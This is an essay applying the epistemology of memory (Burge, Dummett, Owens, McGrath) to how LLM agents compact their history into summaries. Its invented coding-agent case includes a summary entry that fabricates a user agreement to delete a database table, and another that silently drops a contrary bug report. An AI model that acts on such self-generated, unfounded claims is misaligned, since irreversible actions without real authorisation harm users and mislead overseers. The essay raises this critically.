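# Does an AI agent's summary of its own history keep the warrant of its earlier beliefs?

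## What compaction does to an agent's history, and what warrant is

The epistemology of memory is the study of how people keep knowledge and reasonable belief over time. Its central dispute is whether memory can add to the support for a belief. Preservationists hold, roughly, that memory only carries forward the support a belief already had. Generativists, led by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, reply that a remembered belief can be better supported than it was when the person formed it.

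Both camps had human beings in mind, but the question also arises for software agents built on large language models. Such an agent may work on one task for hours, though its model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. The agent therefore periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, usually written by the same model, and continues from there. Engineers call this compaction. Afterwards the agent acts on statements whose grounds may be missing from the summary, and it is not obvious that those statements keep the support that the earlier work gave them.

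### How an agent replaces its history

An agent here is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or running a test. On each call, the agent sends the model the record so far: the instructions, the user's messages, the model's replies and the output of each action. The record grows with every step, but the model can accept only a limited amount of input, called its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Models also reason less well as their input grows, as Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Compaction Theory*, so agents often shorten the record before it reaches the limit.

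Compaction starts when the token count crosses a threshold. The default is 150,000 tokens in Anthropic's developer documentation, *Compaction*, and 90% of the context window in the *Compaction* settings for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. The agent then sends the model the history with an instruction at the end to write a summary. In its default instruction, Anthropic explains that the raw history "may not be accessible and will be replaced with this summary", and asks for anything helpful, including the state of the task, next steps and things learned. It does not ask the model to record where a statement came from or how sure the model was of it. Developers can substitute their own instruction, and some do. In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) asked for a concise summary of progress, key decisions, constraints and any references needed to continue. They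 had the model write for "another agent" that would take over, although the same model then resumed the work.

In a slightly simplified version of Jiang and colleagues' notation, I is the original task, h is the history at the moment of compaction and q is the instruction to summarise. Given h followed by q, the model produces a summary m. The agent's new context is then (I, m, the last k steps), where a step is one action and its result. In their experiments k was 1, so the task and the latest step kept their original wording, and everything in between reached the model only through m.

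Agents often keep the full transcript on disk, but Tirmazi and colleagues found that they do not work from it, largely because doing so would be expensive and slow. For a session of 800,000 tokens, writing a fresh 100,000-token summary from the full record would cost about $13 with Claude Fable 5, and generating the text would take about 26 minutes. Doing that for every new query would be impractical, so agents carry the existing summary forward.

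When the context fills again, the model summarises a record that begins with its own earlier summary, so the second summary cannot recover what the first left out. *Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) prints two successive summaries from a customer-service agent working through five tickets. The first included the tracking number that one customer had reported as invalid and, for another ticket, named both the product ordered and the product that arrived. The second had only "tracking number reported invalid" and "wrong item received". This did no harm, because the agent had already closed both tickets. But a third summary could not have restored the tracking number, which was no longer in the record being summarised.

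Systems compact their history in different ways. Tirmazi and colleagues distinguish selection, in which the agent keeps some items of its history and drops the rest, from generation, in which a model writes new text. The difference matters for warrant because a user, a tool or the model produced each selected item, though it may have lost its context, whereas generation can produce a sentence with no counterpart in the history. Many agents combine the two. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a variant that keeps recent turns word for word and summarises only the older ones. OpenAI offers a form of compaction that returns an encrypted item not meant for people to read, so nobody outside the company can inspect it statement by statement. The readable summary that an agent's own model writes bears most directly on the philosophical dispute. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026)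 calls compaction lossy by design because the model must choose what to keep before anyone knows what the task will require next. It documents summaries that dropped needed facts and a few that invented facts.

### Warrant, defeaters and forgetting

Warrant is whatever makes a belief well supported. It includes justification, which rests on reasons the believer has, and entitlement, which needs no stated reasons. A juror who has weighed the testimony has justification for her verdict. A small child who sees that it is raining is entitled to believe it, even if she can't explain why she should trust her eyesight.

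A defeater is a reason to doubt a belief, or to doubt that its support is good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* gives an example of each. You believe there are boxes in the basement because you saw them this morning. Your spouse might then give you a reason to doubt the belief, by telling you that the children have since carried the boxes outside, or a reason to doubt your evidence for it, by telling you that what you saw was the attic.

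Because a defeater can turn up after a belief is formed, philosophers distinguish prima facie from ultima facie warrant. Prima facie warrant is the warrant a belief has if nothing counts against it, and ultima facie warrant is what remains after all defeaters are taken into account. A traveller who reads 9:40 on the departures board has prima facie warrant for believing that her train leaves at 9:40. If she then hears that the board has been frozen since yesterday, she has no ultima facie warrant for that belief.

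Forgetting complicates this picture, for example in cases of forgotten evidence, where a person keeps a belief but loses the reasons for it. You may be sure that an acquaintance is called Fred but not remember whether he or a friend told you. Most people judge that such a belief is still reasonable, but it is hard to explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* lists three things that may have happened to the original justification: it was replaced by other justification, it was lost without replacement, or it was never lost.

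In cases of forgotten defeat, you forget the reason against a belief (the defeater) but keep the belief. For example, you forget what your spouse said and still believe that there are boxes in the basement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes under this heading beliefs that never had any support, held by someone who has forgotten that fact. Richard Feldman and Matthew McGrath argue that a forgotten defeater no longer bears on what you should believe, since you are left with reasons for the belief and none against it. Alvin Goldman and others find it implausible that forgetting something could make a belief better justified. If you remember that there was some reason to doubt the belief but not what it was, you arguably still have a defeater, because evidence that you once had a reason for doubt is itself a reason for doubt. An agent would be in that position if its summary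 read "there was some problem with this library, details lost", but not if the summary left the problem out.

### Two theses under the name of preservationism

"Preservationism" covers two claims that much of the literature conflates. According to the retention thesis, if a person is warranted in believing something at time t1 and keeps that belief in memory until t2, the belief is prima facie warranted at t2. According to the anti-generation thesis, a remembered belief has at most the warrant it had before, unless it gains new support from another source. Both critics and defenders know the anti-generation thesis by the slogan "garbage in, garbage out".

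The anti-generation thesis and the retention thesis are independent. Let W1 and W2 be a belief's degrees of prima facie warrant at t1 and t2, and suppose that it has gained no new support from elsewhere. The anti-generation thesis is that W2 ≤ W1. The retention thesis is that if W1 is high enough for warranted belief, so is W2. Suppose a belief loses its warrant as soon as its holder forgets the evidence, and memory supplies none to replace it. Your belief about Fred's name then has no warrant left, which violates the retention thesis but not the anti-generation thesis. If instead beliefs keep their warrant and a clear recollection can add some, the retention thesis holds and the anti-generation thesis fails.

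Goldman and Thomas Senor accept both theses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Michael Huemer among the defenders of retention, but he also argued that seeming to remember something can give a person new justification for believing it. Fewer philosophers explicitly accept the anti-generation thesis alone, though it doesn't require memory to preserve warrant.

The retention thesis lets a past state directly support a present belief, so it conflicts with the view that only what a subject has now can do that. The anti-generation thesis alone does not imply that past states can directly support present beliefs. How the theses apply to a summary also depends on which kind of warrant is meant. Someone who loses a misleading defeater may gain ultima facie warrant for a belief while the prima facie warrant does not change. Senor has used this to argue that in some supposed cases of memory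 creating warrant, old support is simply no longer defeated.

The third point is the most awkward for preservationists. The retention thesis applies only where memory has kept the belief, and psychologists now think that human memory routinely alters what it stores. If so, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the thesis may apply to very little unless its defenders can explain how a belief survives a change in its content. The same objection can be raised against a summary that a model has written afresh.

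### A summary with five entries

Here, an agent's belief is any content that the agent relies on as a premise in reasoning and action. Some philosophers would consider this definition too loose. Andrew Moon, for instance, holds that nobody can use a proposition as a premise in a justifying inference without believing it in the full sense, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a scientist may reason well from a theory she takes to be only approximately true. The looser definition is enough for this discussion. An agent that sets a delay to 30 seconds because its context contains the figure 30 has used a premise, and we can ask how well supported that premise was whether or not the agent has a mind.

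In this invented case, a coding agent is moving a web service from an old database to a new one while looking for a memory leak. When its context fills, its model writes a summary, and the agent continues with the summary in place of the history. The summary entries, meaning the single statements in the compacted history, include these five.

| Summary entry | What lay behind it |
|---|---|
| (a) The timeout is 30 seconds. | The agent read the value in a configuration file. |
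| (b) The memory leak is in the cache module. | The agent inferred this from three of four profiling runs. The fourth broke off before it finished. |
| (c) Staging uses the old database. | A user said so, but only tentatively. |
| (d) The library is thread-safe. | The agent believed this despite having seen a bug report to the contrary, which the summary omits. |
| (e) Delete the old table, as agreed. | Nobody agreed to this. |

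Entry (a) resembles the case of Fred's name, because the belief was well supported at first but its source has been forgotten. The agent is better off than most people who forget a source, though, because it could open the file again. Entry (b) has also lost its evidence, along with a qualification, since the runs supported something closer to "probably in the cache module". Entry (c) has lost the user's hesitation. Both (b) and (c) no longer show their epistemic standing, meaning how well established a statement was, as its hedges, source and date would indicate. The source is also part of a statement's provenance, the record of where it came from, which all five entries lack.

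Entry (d) is a case of forgotten defeat. The bug report was evidence against the belief, whatever originally supported it, and the agent that continues from the summary has no trace of the report. Entry (e) differs from the usual examples because there was no earlier belief for memory to keep. The retention thesis therefore does not apply, and the words "as agreed" refer to a source that never existed.

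All five entries are short, flat statements, and a model reading the summary can't tell from the wording that (a) deserves more trust than (e). Suppose the agent now sets a retry delay based on (a), rewrites the cache module because of (b), runs its tests against staging because of (c), shares one copy of the library between threads because of (d), and drops the table because of (e). Does its reliance on each entry have the warrant that the earlier work supplied, a new warrant acquired at or after compaction, or no warrant?

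## Burge: memory carries a step of reasoning forward with its warrant

When an agent relies on a summary entry, it keeps the warrant from its earlier work only if something carries that warrant across the compaction. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that memory does this in humans, and that nobody could reason for longer than a moment if it did not. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, rejects preservationism, the view that memory preserves warrant, but thinks Burge gives arguably its best defence. Burge's argument begins with mathematical proof, but he later applied it to inference in general.

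### Why a long proof needs memory

Burge (1993), in *Content preservation*, starts from a remark by Descartes about long deductions. Someone who finishes a long deduction does not have all its steps in mind at once, but only remembers having gone through them one by one. Descartes thought that she could still know the conclusion by demonstration, and with certainty if the premises were evident. Burge leaves certainty aside but agrees that the knowledge is demonstrative and a priori. By "a priori" he means that the warrant gets none of its force from particular sense experiences or perceptual beliefs. Roderick Chisholm, by contrast, had held that because a long deduction relies on memory, the person who carries it out does not come to know its conclusion a priori.

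Suppose a student wants to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational. She first proves a lemma, a minor result used in the main proof: if n² is even, then n is even. (If n were odd, it would equal 2k + 1 for some whole number k, and n² would equal 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd.) She sets the lemma aside and supposes that √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor. Squaring gives p² = 2q², so p² is even and, by the lemma, p is even. Writing p as 2r gives 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r². This means q² is even and, by the lemma again, q is even. But then p and q share the factor 2, contrary to what she supposed, so √2 cannot be a fraction.

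The student uses the lemma twice without proving it again. By the second use she may have lost track of the algebra that established it. Yet her proof is no good unless she is still warranted in accepting the lemma at that point. Burge's argument generalises from cases like hers:

1. Reasoning takes time, so a reasoner has usually moved on from a step before she draws the conclusion that depends on it.
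2. The step supports the conclusion only if she is still warranted in accepting it when she uses it.
3. She cannot renew the warrant by proving the step again at every use, because the new proof would also take time and have steps of its own.
4. So if reasoning over time ever warrants a conclusion, memory must hold the earlier steps in place with their warrant.

In "Memory and Persons" (2003), Burge extended the point to all inference, practical as well as theoretical. In *Is Memory Preservation?*, Matthen quotes him as saying that inference presupposes that "a step invoked earlier can be reinvoked with unchanged warrant". Burge thinks this presupposition is part of what inference is. His argument requires only that enough warrant remains, not that the amount stays the same. If the amount does stay the same (W2 = W1), both the retention thesis and the anti-generation thesis hold for that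 step.

Burge calls the kind of memory that carries a step of reasoning forward purely preservative memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* contrasts it with remembering an experience from one's own perspective, such as blowing out the candles at one's fourteenth birthday party, and with recalling a fact, such as that the United States repeatedly tried to assassinate Fidel Castro. Purely preservative memory keeps a content available for later use, along with its warrant and the person's attitude toward it. It must also mark the step as the reasoner's own. Otherwise, Burge argues, relying on the step could not support her conclusion, and she would have to acquire the step's warrant again each time.

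### Relying on memory without arguing from it

We could describe the student's reasoning in two ways when she returns to her lemma. She could be reasoning, "If n² is even, n is even; q² is even; so q is even." Or she could be reasoning, "I seem to remember proving that if n² is even, n is even; what I seem to remember proving is usually true; so q is probably even." The second argument has a premise about her track record, which she supports with empirical evidence. If every long proof worked like that, pure mathematics would rest partly on the psychology of mathematicians, and its theorems would be only probable.

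Burge holds that the first description is correct. On his view, memory preserves the propositions that belong to the proof "together with their judgmental force" (quoted in Christensen and Kornblith 1997, *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*), and adds none about the reasoner or her past. The student remembers the lemma as settled and can use it without first asking whether to accept it. Burge admits that memory can fail. But if this meant that a proof needed premises about memory, all reasoning would need them, which he finds unacceptable. The extra premises also would not free the student from relying on memory, since she would have to remember them too until she used them.

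Premises about memory become relevant when someone has a special reason to doubt her memory. A student who learns that her medication causes false recollections can no longer simply use the lemma, and has to consider how far to trust her memory of it. An agent would be in a similar position if its instructions included a warning that earlier summaries of the task had contained errors.

Without such a warning, Burge says, the student may trust her memory even if she has no evidence that it is reliable, because she has an entitlement, the kind of warrant that needs no stated reasons. In 1993 he distinguished entitlement from justification by access. A person can access the reasons that justify her belief, but she need not understand, or even have access to, what entitles her to rely on perception or memory. According to Graham's *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (2018), Burge had dropped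 the test of access by 2011 and asked instead whether reasons play any part in the warrant. Perception is the clearest case of entitlement. A person is entitled to a perceptual belief if it comes from a natural competence that is working properly, is of a reliable type in the relevant kind of environment, and takes its content from perceptual states that are reliably accurate. She does not use these conditions as evidence, and she may never have thought about them.

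Memory's reliability has a similar role. In *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's collected papers on epistemology, Begby explains that certain empirical facts must hold for a person to have the warrant, including that her faculties work properly, but that these facts are not part of the warrant itself. As Graham describes it, purely preservative memory lets warrant pass from premises to conclusion without adding any. It also preserves the kind of warrant each step has, whether empirical or a priori.

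Burge distinguishes what supports a belief from what could defeat it. If the student discovered that her memory was faulty, she would have to reconsider her lemma, but it does not follow that her warrant had depended on evidence about her memory. Empirical evidence that she was not functioning normally could take away her warrant even if no empirical evidence had contributed to it.

Burge first used this account of memory to support a claim about learning from other people's words. He had given up that claim by 2011, but the account of memory does not depend on it.

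### If memory rebuilds what it stores

Christensen and Kornblith doubt that the kind of warrant a belief has can depend on whether the reasoner states a premise about her memory or relies on her memory without stating one. They imagine a woman called Annie who believes Pythagoras's theorem but has forgotten how she learned it. She may have seen a proof, taken her teacher's word for it, or believed another student after deciding that he was not lying. If her belief would not be warranted a priori even if she had once proved the theorem, then relying on preservative memory does destroy a priori warrant. If it is warranted a priori however she learned the theorem, then so is her belief that she lives in Hinesburg, which she holds from memory in the same way. If the answer depends on how she learned the theorem, then two people with exactly the same present beliefs, reasons and memories could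 have different kinds of warrant because one of them worked through a proof 20 years ago.

Burge accepts that Annie's warrant depends on her history. His *Interlocution, perception, and memory* (1997) replies to Christensen and Kornblith, and Graham cites it for the view that preserved warrant is of the same kind as the original. Christensen and Kornblith concede that this dependence on history may not trouble philosophers who let warrant depend on facts outside the believer's present grasp. Annie's case is therefore persuasive mainly to people who already think that warrant depends only on the believer's present state.

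Christensen and Kornblith's other objection is that memory does more than preserve beliefs. Psychologists have found that a person's other beliefs and interests affect what she encodes, how she stores it and what she retrieves. The phrase "purely preservative" suggests instead what Christensen and Kornblith call a Hall of Records, where beliefs are stored and later retrieved unaltered. They conclude that when empirical beliefs help to maintain a memory, the warrant it gives is partly empirical too.

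Christensen and Kornblith support this with a pair of examples. Sophie and Sam both believe that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. Both formed the belief for good reasons that they have since forgotten, and they still remember it only because inference connects it with their other beliefs about the Vikings. Sophie learned those other things in an excellent course. Sam got most of his from a crackpot's book, according to which the Vikings invented the electric light bulb and discovered the polio vaccine. The book contains no claim about who reached America first. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's is not. They also reject the suggestion that Sam has a warrant that is defeated, because the book's faults give him no reason to doubt either the claim about Columbus or his own memory.

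Sam's case is more relevant to an agent than Annie's. The agent got entries (a) and (b) from a file and from test runs, so their warrant was empirical from the start and they have no a priori status to lose. But Sam's belief was warranted at first, and he has kept it and has no defeater. If it is now unwarranted, the retention thesis is false.

That verdict is open to question. Many people use a nonsense sentence to remember the colours of the rainbow, and their beliefs about the rainbow are no less warranted for that. A defender of Burge can likewise say that Sam's theories cause him to keep his belief but are not his grounds for it. Christensen and Kornblith find this implausible because the connections between the theories and the belief are inferential. Yet the example leaves it unclear whether Sam now infers the claim about Columbus from his other beliefs. If he does, he has replaced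 a good basis with a bad one, and Burge can agree that the old warrant no longer supports his belief. If he does not, it is hard to see why the theories would undermine his warrant any more than a mnemonic would.

The psychology of memory is also less of a threat to the warrant of remembered proofs than it first appears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for calling memory constructive is clearest for episodic memory, the memory of events. A lemma is not an event, so the case applies less clearly to remembering one. Christensen and Kornblith themselves allow that some remembered mathematical beliefs may not depend on any empirical belief, and they think empirical research has to settle how many.

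Something like Sam's situation can arise in compaction, because the model writes each entry with the rest of the record in its context. Suppose the coding agent had guessed early on, for no good reason, that the cache module was causing the memory leak. The model might then include entry (b) because it fits the guess, and leave out the unfinished fourth run because it doesn't. If the guess had only led the model to keep (b), it would have done no more harm than a mnemonic. But it also led the model to drop the fourth run, which changed what the agent now believes it found.

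### Updating a memory, and keeping its content

Matthen agrees with Burge that people can use what they remember without a premise about the reliability of memory, but denies that memory preserves the belief itself. He thinks it preserves a trace, an underlying state from which the mind constructs a belief or an image when needed, using further information. Matthen once believed that Rob Feenie was the executive chef of Lumière, a restaurant in Vancouver. If a friend tells him that someone else now has the job, he forgets nothing, but comes to believe that Feenie used to be the chef. The same trace can lead to either belief, depending on what else he knows.

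Remembering an episode takes more. To conclude that he ate a grilled tomato at lunch yesterday, Matthen has to place the remembered scene in time, which he can do by retracing his steps from lunch to the present. He can't do this for older memories, so he dates an election in Iran by recalling that he read about it while thinking about his move to Toronto, which he knows was in 2006. The remembered image may also differ from the original experience. Freud described a childhood memory in which he saw himself playing in a meadow with two other children, a view he can never have had.

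This makes little difference to the student's proof. Matthen allows that a short-term buffer may hold experience more or less literally, possibly long enough for a person to grasp a proof. Arithmetical sentences also express the same proposition whenever anyone uses them, so the lemma needs no correction for the passage of time. In other cases, Burge could reply that changing "is" to "was" is how a person retains the same content. Matthen grants this but insists that the change requires information the original belief did not contain. He suggests that his thesis may be "only a small correction" to Burge.

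Entry (a) needs a larger correction. When the agent read the configuration file, it learned that the timeout was 30 seconds at that moment, but the summary entry is in the present tense. If the agent has been editing configuration files as part of the move to the new database, the value may no longer be 30, and the original reading warrants only the statement about the past. To set a retry delay now, the agent also needs the premise that the value hasn't changed since. It could check the value by opening the file again, but it can't tell from an undated entry how much time has passed.

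Lawlor (2002), in *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation*, sides with Burge against Christensen and Kornblith, but thinks that his defenders must explain how memory preserves content. Her answer is anaphoric thinking, in which a later thought takes its content from an earlier one, much as a pronoun can take its reference from an earlier phrase. In "Ann bought a bicycle, and it broke", for example, "it" refers to the bicycle. When the student returns to her lemma, the link to her earlier thought settles which proposition she has in mind, so she does not have to work that out again. Lawlor treats anaphoric thinking as a basic feature of how minds are built, and does not suppose that the mind contains pronouns, as it might if people thought in an inner language. She also concludes that Burge's comparison between memory and testimony has limits.

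A link of this kind could explain how a content stays the same even if much of memory is reconstructive. It does not explain why the warrant is preserved too, since a person can keep thinking of a proposition after losing every reason to believe it. Lawlor's defence still needs Burge's argument about reasoning to explain that. An agent would have something like an anaphoric link if its summary referred to "the timeout value read at step 212" and the agent could look up that step in the stored transcript. Entry (a) has no such link, so the model has to get the entry's content from the words alone.

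### One task across many compactions

Burge's argument applies to steps that a reasoner uses within one stretch of reasoning. McGrath points out that it does not, by itself, cover a belief that someone forms, sets aside and uses much later, when no episode of reasoning connects the two occasions. Burge has also endorsed the wider claim that memory preserves warrant in these cases. On his view, a person who forgets her original reasons does not need new ones, because it is enough that she has retained the belief. But the argument from the needs of reasoning supports only the narrower claim, so it bears on compaction most directly if an agent's work before and after a compaction is a single stretch of reasoning.

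There is a good case that the coding agent's work across compactions is one piece of reasoning. The agent has one task, whose wording can survive every compaction, and its last action may depend on something it found in the first hour, much as the conclusion about √2 depends on the lemma. A token count triggers compaction, regardless of where one line of thought ends and another starts. A mathematician who fills a notebook and copies her lemmas into the next one has not begun a new proof. It also doesn't seem to matter that the lemmas are on paper. Munroe observes in *What's So Special About Reasoning?* that people often use objects around them to represent what they are reasoning about, and one of his examples is writing premises and lemmas on a whiteboard.

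Above all, the agent, like the student, cannot establish every step again. If it reread every file and repeated every profiling run after each compaction, it would fill its context, trigger another compaction, and have to start over. If warrant required this, no agent could complete, with warrant, a task whose evidence exceeded its context window. So anyone who thinks that an agent's earlier work ever supports its conclusions on a very long task must also think that compaction can carry steps forward with their warrant.

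Compaction may not meet Burge's requirement that a step be marked as the reasoner's own. Jiang and colleagues had a model write its summary for "another agent", which invited the model that resumed the work to treat the entries as someone else's findings. But a developer can easily change that wording, so the objection applies to that instruction, not to compaction in general.

If the case succeeds, the agent can use entry (a) much as the student uses her lemma, as long as the value has not changed. The agent needs no premise about how accurate its summaries usually are, and (a) does not lose its warrant merely because the file's contents have left the context. The argument supports entry (b) less well, because the summary dropped the word "probably". Memory preserves a step only if the same content comes back with the same force, and the summary's flat statement is stronger than anything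 the agent established. Similarly, if the student had checked her lemma only for numbers up to 100, her need to rely on earlier steps would not justify using it for all whole numbers.

Even for entry (a), Burge's conclusion is conditional. He shows what must be true if reasoning over time is to warrant its conclusions, but not that any particular mechanism meets the requirement. This gap is easy to miss with human beings, because hardly anyone doubts that people know the results of some long proofs, so something in them must preserve the steps well enough. Assuming the same of an agent with an untested method of compaction would beg the question. A sceptic could accept Burge's whole argument and argue that the agent's conclusions are not warranted because its method does not preserve the steps.

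Calling the mechanism "preservative memory" does not show that it preserves warrant. McGrath notes that Burge sometimes seems to define preservative memory as memory that preserves warrant. On that definition it cannot fail to preserve warrant, but it is an open question whether a person or an agent has such memory. McGrath prefers to define it as the ability to retain beliefs and other states with content, and then to ask whether their warrant is retained too.

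On Burge's account of entitlement, as Graham explains it, a belief has prima facie warrant when a competence that is reliable in normal conditions forms or sustains it by working normally. If memory malfunctions, no warrant passes from the premises to the conclusion, whatever the reasoner presupposes. By this standard, entry (a) in the summary keeps its warrant only if the model is reliable at carrying over statements of that sort, such as a number from a file, and worked normally on this occasion. The agent does not have to know that these conditions hold. Engineers can test how often a model carries such statements over correctly, but Burge denies that entitlement ever consists in reliability alone. It is also unclear what counts as working normally when a developer can rewrite the instruction for summaries at any time.

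The agent's readiness to rely on its earlier steps doesn't show which entries have kept their warrant. It has to take many things as settled to finish the task, and it may take the invented entry (e) as settled just as readily as entry (a).

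## Dummett and Owens: to remember is to keep earlier knowledge

People mostly remember things they learned years ago, for no particular purpose, and they can't say how they learned them. Unlike the beliefs Burge discusses, these were never steps in a long argument, but Dummett's and Owens's accounts cover them too. Dummett (1993) says in *Testimony and Memory* that a person who remembers something still has knowledge that she gained earlier in some other way. Owens (1999) argues in *The authority of memory* that a remembered belief can stay rational because of evidence the believer has forgotten.

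### Lincoln at Ford's Theater

The best support for this family of views comes from cases of forgotten evidence. Senor (2007), in *Preserving Preservationism*, uses his own belief that an assassin killed Abraham Lincoln in Ford's Theater. When he formed the belief, he could have named a ground for it, such as a reliable teacher's word or a history textbook. He has since forgotten the ground, but he still takes the belief to be justified and probably knowledge. Almost everyone has many such beliefs. His explanation is that the forgotten evidence still justifies the belief.

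The alternative is that something he has now justifies it. McGrath looked for such a justification for his belief that Rome and Carthage fought exactly three Punic Wars. The other facts he knows about the wars hardly bear on how many there were. He has better evidence of this kind for rain later in the week, because he just looked at a weather forecast, yet it is reasonable for him to be surer of the three wars. He could also argue from the reliability of his memory, but a young child can have reasonable memory beliefs without any beliefs about her memory. The experience of seeming to remember is a more promising candidate, and the present-evidence view relies on it heavily. McGrath objects that remembered beliefs often come up in reasoning without any such experience.

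If none of these provides justification, and the past does not count either, very little of what people believe is justified. Alvin Goldman, quoted in *About Time (and Place and Memory)*, calls this outcome "continual clearing of the justificational slate" and considers it catastrophic. In *Against overconfidence*, Egeland (2020) says that two problems mainly motivate preservationism, forgotten evidence and how to account for the justification of beliefs that a person has stored but is not thinking about. Egeland argues that a view on which justification must be accessible to the believer can solve both problems equally well.

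The Lincoln example supports the retention thesis without appealing to the needs of reasoning, but it doesn't support the anti-generation thesis. It involves a belief that was well supported at the start and still is, so it doesn't show whether a badly supported belief could become better supported.

Critics have also questioned how often people keep a belief after losing all their evidence for it. Goldman imagined two people who hold the same belief from memory and have irreversibly forgotten their evidence for it, which was good in one case and bad in the other. Sakuragi, in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence*, argues that this pair threatens the present-evidence view only on a naive picture of how someone retains a belief after forgetting the evidence. That may be right about people, but the naive picture is nearly accurate for an agent, because compaction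 can remove every profiling run from the context and leave the sentence about the memory leak.

### Dummett: memory and testimony as channels

Dummett denies that memory is a source of knowledge, and denies even more firmly that it is a ground. Senor's knowledge about Lincoln came from a teacher or a book, and memory has only maintained it. If someone asks how he knows and he replies "I remember", he indicates that he learned this earlier, but he gives no evidence about Lincoln.

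On this account, testimony has the same role between people that memory has within one life. When a teacher tells a class where Lincoln's assassination took place, she passes on knowledge she acquired in some other way. Dummett thinks the analogy is so close that a sceptic cannot accept memory as a channel for knowledge and reject testimony. He argues that refusing to believe something because one has only been told it is as short-sighted as refusing to believe something because one only remembers it. He treats lying as an abnormal use of language, because words could not mean what they do if lying were normal.

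If the teacher did not know something, her pupils do not come to know it from her. Likewise, a person who never knew something cannot later know it just by remembering. Since nobody can know a falsehood, a false belief is never knowledge that teaching or memory could pass on, however good the evidence for it was.

Some philosophers deny that remembering requires knowing. Suppose you know that Plato taught Aristotle, and your friends, as a prank, give you convincing reasons to think that Plato never existed. You stubbornly go on believing that he taught Aristotle, but you no longer know it. Robert Audi and Sven Bernecker would say that you still remember it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unclear why we should call this remembering, when you may merely have kept a true belief. Both sides agree that the prank has removed the support that knowledge needs, so their disagreement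 matters little to the question of warrant.

Dummett's account leaves open what supports a belief once the evidence has gone. Longworth (2021) suggests in *Preserving Reasons* that retaining the knowledge that p gives someone a conclusive reason to believe it, the fact that p, even if she has forgotten how she learned it. He thinks of memory as continuous possession, as when curtains keep their colour. He classes a message that someone leaves for herself as testimony, because it seems to pass on reasons only if she has lost the belief, or her hold on the reasons, by the time she reads it.

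It matters a great deal to Longworth whether a compaction summary is more like a memory or more like such a message. It matters much less to Dummett, who thinks both can deliver knowledge but not create it. Entry (c), that staging uses the old database, fails Dummett's test either way, because the user was only guessing and so the agent had no knowledge to keep.

### Owens: how a past judgement keeps its authority

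Suppose a woman judged last year that a certain bridge was unsafe, and no longer remembers why. Owens denies that her earlier judgement gets its present authority from being evidence about the bridge. He holds that to believe something is to have closed the question. If she were treating her memory as evidence, the bridge's safety would still be an open question for her, and she would not yet believe that it was unsafe. So, on his view, memory cannot sustain a belief by supplying evidence for it.

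A past belief also has no special weight as evidence once the person has given it up. Someone who has stopped trusting her memory for dates may find that "New Year's Day" still comes to mind whenever she is asked for her birthday. John Pollock held that this impression is evidence, though her distrust undermines it. Owens holds that it is not evidence at all until she has grounds for thinking such impressions tend to be accurate.

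In his view, memory preserves a belief together with the force of the evidence that produced it. He calls this force cognitive inertia, and it determines how much contrary evidence is needed to reopen the question. In a memory that works well, the inertia is proportional to the strength of the original evidence and declines over time as the memory becomes less reliable. A summary entry doesn't decline in this way, so the sentence "The timeout is 30 seconds" looks as firm after ten compactions as it did after one.

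Proportion alone is not enough, as Owens shows with the example of a jealous man. In a calm moment, the man concludes on good evidence that his partner is faithful. He knows he will lose this belief in his next fit of jealousy, so he has a hypnotist fix it in place. Afterwards, only events that would trouble any reasonable person can shake his trust. But if the hypnosis would have worked equally well without the evidence, it has replaced the evidence as the cause of his belief, and he has kept the belief without keeping its rationality.

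A person who relies on a sound memory may transfer responsibility for justifying the belief to her earlier self, who had the evidence. Sometimes the earlier self cannot meet that responsibility. Owens imagines that he once wanted the comfort of believing that Hitler had killed himself, and so came to believe it while there was still real doubt. Years later, having forgotten how he formed the belief, he reads that a witness has seen an elderly Hitler in South America, and dismisses the report. Owens says that his belief is unjustified, but that it may still be reasonable for him not to reconsider it. In other cases, the transfer itself fails. Someone learns that his car's registration ends with an A but comes to remember that it begins with an A. His earlier self never believed that, so nobody is responsible for justifying it, and the belief is unjustified although he has done nothing wrong.

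In *Reason Without Freedom* (2000), Owens extends the account to testimony and holds that memory and testimony can both preserve a justified belief without preserving the evidence for it. This seems to conflict with his 1996 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites for cases in which memory yields a new justified belief. For example, a witness may recall a detail of an event that she didn't notice at the time, and only then form a belief about it.

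The two positions fit together because they concern different kinds of memory. When someone remembers an experience, the remembered scene is separate from the belief she bases on it, so she can find something new in the scene. When she remembers a fact, Owens thinks there is only the belief. Senor, who defends the anti-generation thesis, also accepts the witness's case, since his thesis is about beliefs that a person already had. An agent can be in the witness's position with any steps it has kept word for word, and may notice an error message in them that it had passed over. It cannot do this with a profiling run if it has kept only the conclusion.

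### Naylor and McGrath: what does the supporting now?

Andrew Naylor, another defender of preservationism, holds that whatever made a remembered belief prima facie justified originally also makes it prima facie justified now. If Senor learned about Ford's Theater from a teacher, the teacher's word still justifies his belief today. Owens likewise holds that the grounds of a remembered belief are the original ones, though his account also depends on the force with which memory holds the belief.

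McGrath points out that a preservationist could instead say the belief is justified because the person has kept it since rationally forming it. The old evidence would then have mattered only when she formed the belief, whereas on Naylor's version it still limits what she may believe.

McGrath's own view, epistemic conservatism, doesn't require a good start. It is prima facie rational for a person to keep believing what she already believes, and only special reasons against the belief can change that. He imagines that you once believed your six-year-old son when he told you that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War. That was irrational, since you had good reason to doubt him, and the belief is false. You have since forgotten where you got it. McGrath argues that it is now rational for you to keep the belief, because from your present point of view it is no different from your belief that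 there were three Punic Wars, and it would be arbitrary to give up one and keep the other.

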